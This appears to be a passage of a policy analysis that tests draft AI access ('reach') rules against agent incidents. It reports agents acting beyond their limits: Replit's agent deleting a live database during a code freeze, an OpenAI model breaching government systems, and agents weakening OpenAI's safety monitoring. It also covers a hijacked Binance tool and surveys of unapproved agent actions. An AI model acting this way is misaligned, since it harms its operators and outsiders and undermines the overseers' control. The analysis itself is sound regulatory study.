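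News accounts identify the AI tool only as an internal one, so its declared task and permissions remain unclear. Two explanations fit the third step. The tool may have had access to the wallet developers' systems, in which case the attackers took over a tool with powerful credentials. Or they may have used it mainly as a capable assistant, for example to search the company's code for weaknesses, and got in some other way. Constantin first says the tool controlled the wallets themselves, but the step-by-step account in the same article says only that it controlled the developers' systems.

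There is weak evidence that access had become too wide. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said some employees' permissions had been loosened during the company's AI push and promised to tighten them. That remark was about staff, and the short article does not connect it to the hijacked tool. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has also rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers.

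The theft exposes a gap in the draft reach rule, which requires deployers to limit access but not to be able to withdraw it quickly. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because suspending withdrawals did not stop every kind of transfer. Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the thieves' authorisations while the attack was under way. A deployer could test how quickly it can withdraw access by revoking an agent's credentials in a drill and timing how long the agent can still act.

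### A deleted database and a vending machine

The case that most clearly supports a reach rule happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without permission. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It then wrote that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin restored the data.

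The agent already had permission to alter the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction in its input. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This would limit the agent's access whether or not the model follows instructions.

Anthropic's vending machine experiment also began in 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues write that in the first round, Anthropic asked Claude to choose stock, set prices and make a profit in a small office. After a month the business had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It used only the powers that Anthropic had given it, and the losses were trivial.

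### How the three rules would have treated these cases

The table applies the three rules from the earlier comparison, using the draft for reach.

| Deployment | Purpose | Capability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Not flagged | Developer probably covered, but for catastrophic risks | Not clearly flagged |
| Binance's AI tool | Probably not flagged | Duties for the model's developer at most | Flagged if it could control the developers' systems |
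| Replit's coding agent | Not flagged | Duties for the model's developer at most | Flagged |
| Vending machine agent | Not flagged | Duties for the model's developer at most | Probably not flagged |

More honest declarations of purpose would not have helped in the three cases where the purpose is known. OpenAI's model was in fact meant to research public statistics, and Replit's agent was a tool for writing software. Neither use is on the AI Act's high-risk list.

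A capability rule works better for OpenAI's model, because laws such as California's require large developers to assess risks from using their models internally. But those laws address catastrophic risks, so assessors could have correctly concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still have missed the danger to a statistics server.

Replit's agent meets the draft's "change" condition, because it could alter a live production system. The draft would have required its deployer to enforce limits outside the model, and a read-only permission during the freeze would have prevented the deletion. The vending machine agent could spend money, but probably less than the draft's limit of €1,000 a day. Excluding it from the draft's requirements seems right, given how little money it lost.

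The draft handles the Medicare case poorly. Nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that the research environment contained personnel files, passwords or any other listed resource, so web access alone would not have given the model elevated reach. But the draft also tells deployers to assume the worst about intermediaries they can't inspect. If that applied to every server on the internet, every agent with an open browser would have elevated reach, and the category would be little use to regulators.

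A narrower fix would add a condition for agents that run on a model able to find software flaws and can send unrestricted requests to the live internet. Controlled network tests can provide evidence that a model can find such flaws. Reach would no longer be the only trigger, because the condition also depends on capability. It would also require the deployer to protect outsiders' systems, whereas the draft mostly protects the deployer's own.

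These four cases can't settle which rule is best, because an agent's access or its handling of money mattered in all of them. Four cases of biased recruitment software would have made the purpose rule look much better. The cases also give no evidence about false alarms. Many coding agents can probably alter a live database and have never damaged one, and the draft would flag all of them.

### How incidents become public

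Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI, whose model had carried it out. OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, which it started after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September.

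The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. There may well have been earlier cases, given how this one came to light.

OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An incident database based on the email would therefore understate the access the model obtained. Kwon said at the inquiry that it is still better to inform people early with partial information. That seems right for the victim, who can start fixing the flaw, but researchers should treat first reports as provisional.

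OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, 11 months before the inquiry. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, could not review tests that old.

Companies also decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Smalley and Greig write that the incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below OpenAI's threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI included it in the September statement anyway. The agents had tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, which is useful evidence of how they behave and which barriers hold. A threshold based only on what an agent obtained would leave out most such attempts.

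Other disclosures contain too little detail for outsiders to work out what access the agents had. In July, Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it did not name. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

The remaining cases became public for different reasons. Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion, and Lemkin was a customer with a large audience and no reason to protect Replit. If the office assistant emailed one salary to a stranger, the employee might never find out, and the company might not want to look. Small leaks through ordinary permissions are therefore probably much more common than public reports of them. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, but this would help only with incidents that companies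 discover.

### What organisations report about their agents

Surveys can include organisations that have never had a public incident. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey, published in October, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The sponsor appears to be Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems. Its vice-president Raghu Nandakumara comments on the findings. The wording of the questions matters because Illumio benefits from evidence that access is too wide.

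Seventy per cent of respondents said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Under the draft reach rule, an organisation must reclassify a deployment if removing an approval step opens a path to a listed resource. If the answers are accurate, many organisations would have had to reclassify at least one deployment within a year, even without connecting new tools.

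Respondents seem to know less about their agents than they think. While 84 per cent claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35 per cent, or about 385 of them, claimed visibility without being able to audit every action. Both answers can be true, because an organisation can know which databases an agent may use without recording each query. But such an organisation would have trouble proving to an auditor that an agent had not used a particular database.

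Three in four organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar shares reported that an agent had got into data it shouldn't have seen, and that one had started an action nobody had approved. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live production environment without anyone checking its work, the kind of access Replit's agent had.

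Most respondents considered it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every possible attack. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, which ranked it last. Guardrails built into the AI, outside containment and human oversight ranked near the top. Nandakumara argues that organisations postpone restrictions, and rarely return to them, because a new agent's permissions are hard to define and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. The low ranking may partly reflect the survey's wording, since a respondent who chose "outside containment" could have meant much the same thing as a list of permissions.

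*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues (2026), documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety.

Even complete entries in the index would leave most questions about reach unanswered. The index describes products, so an entry can record that an agent is able to use a browser or run code, but not that one customer has connected the agent to a personnel database, a connection that determines the reach of that deployment.

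### Why the figures do not give a rate of harm

A regulator deciding how strict to be would like to know how often a deployment with a given kind of access causes harm. The survey counts organisations instead, and an organisation with one agent counts the same as one with a thousand. Suppose that each deployment has a probability *q* of a security issue in a year, and that an organisation has *n* deployments whose results are independent. The probability that it has at least one issue is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The survey's figure of 75 per cent fits very different values of *q*:

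| Deployments per organisation | Yearly probability of an issue for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.4% |

Real organisations differ in size and their deployments share weaknesses, so the true relationship is more complicated, but the survey can't distinguish between these cases. The 75 per cent also includes warning signs, which may have done no harm. But about half of the respondents could not audit every action, so they may have missed some problems. An organisation with good logs could easily report more problems than a careless one with the same agents.

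Incident reports describe harm in detail but rarely include the number of deployments that caused none. OpenAI's review comes closest to providing that number because it covered a known body of activity. If it had found 20 breaches in 2 billion runs, for example, the rate would be one in 100 million. But many of those runs may have had no internet access or no reason to look for restricted data, so the rate among runs that could have caused a breach would be higher. The rate would also come from an experimental model in training, so it would be weak evidence about an assistant that reads a company's email all day.

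To calculate the rate of harm for each kind of access, a regulator would need to know how many deployments have that access and how many of them caused harm. Singapore's guidance recommends that each organisation keep a central register of its agents and their permissions. A regulator could get the first number by collecting totals from many organisations' registers, but the second would still depend on organisations noticing harm and reporting it.
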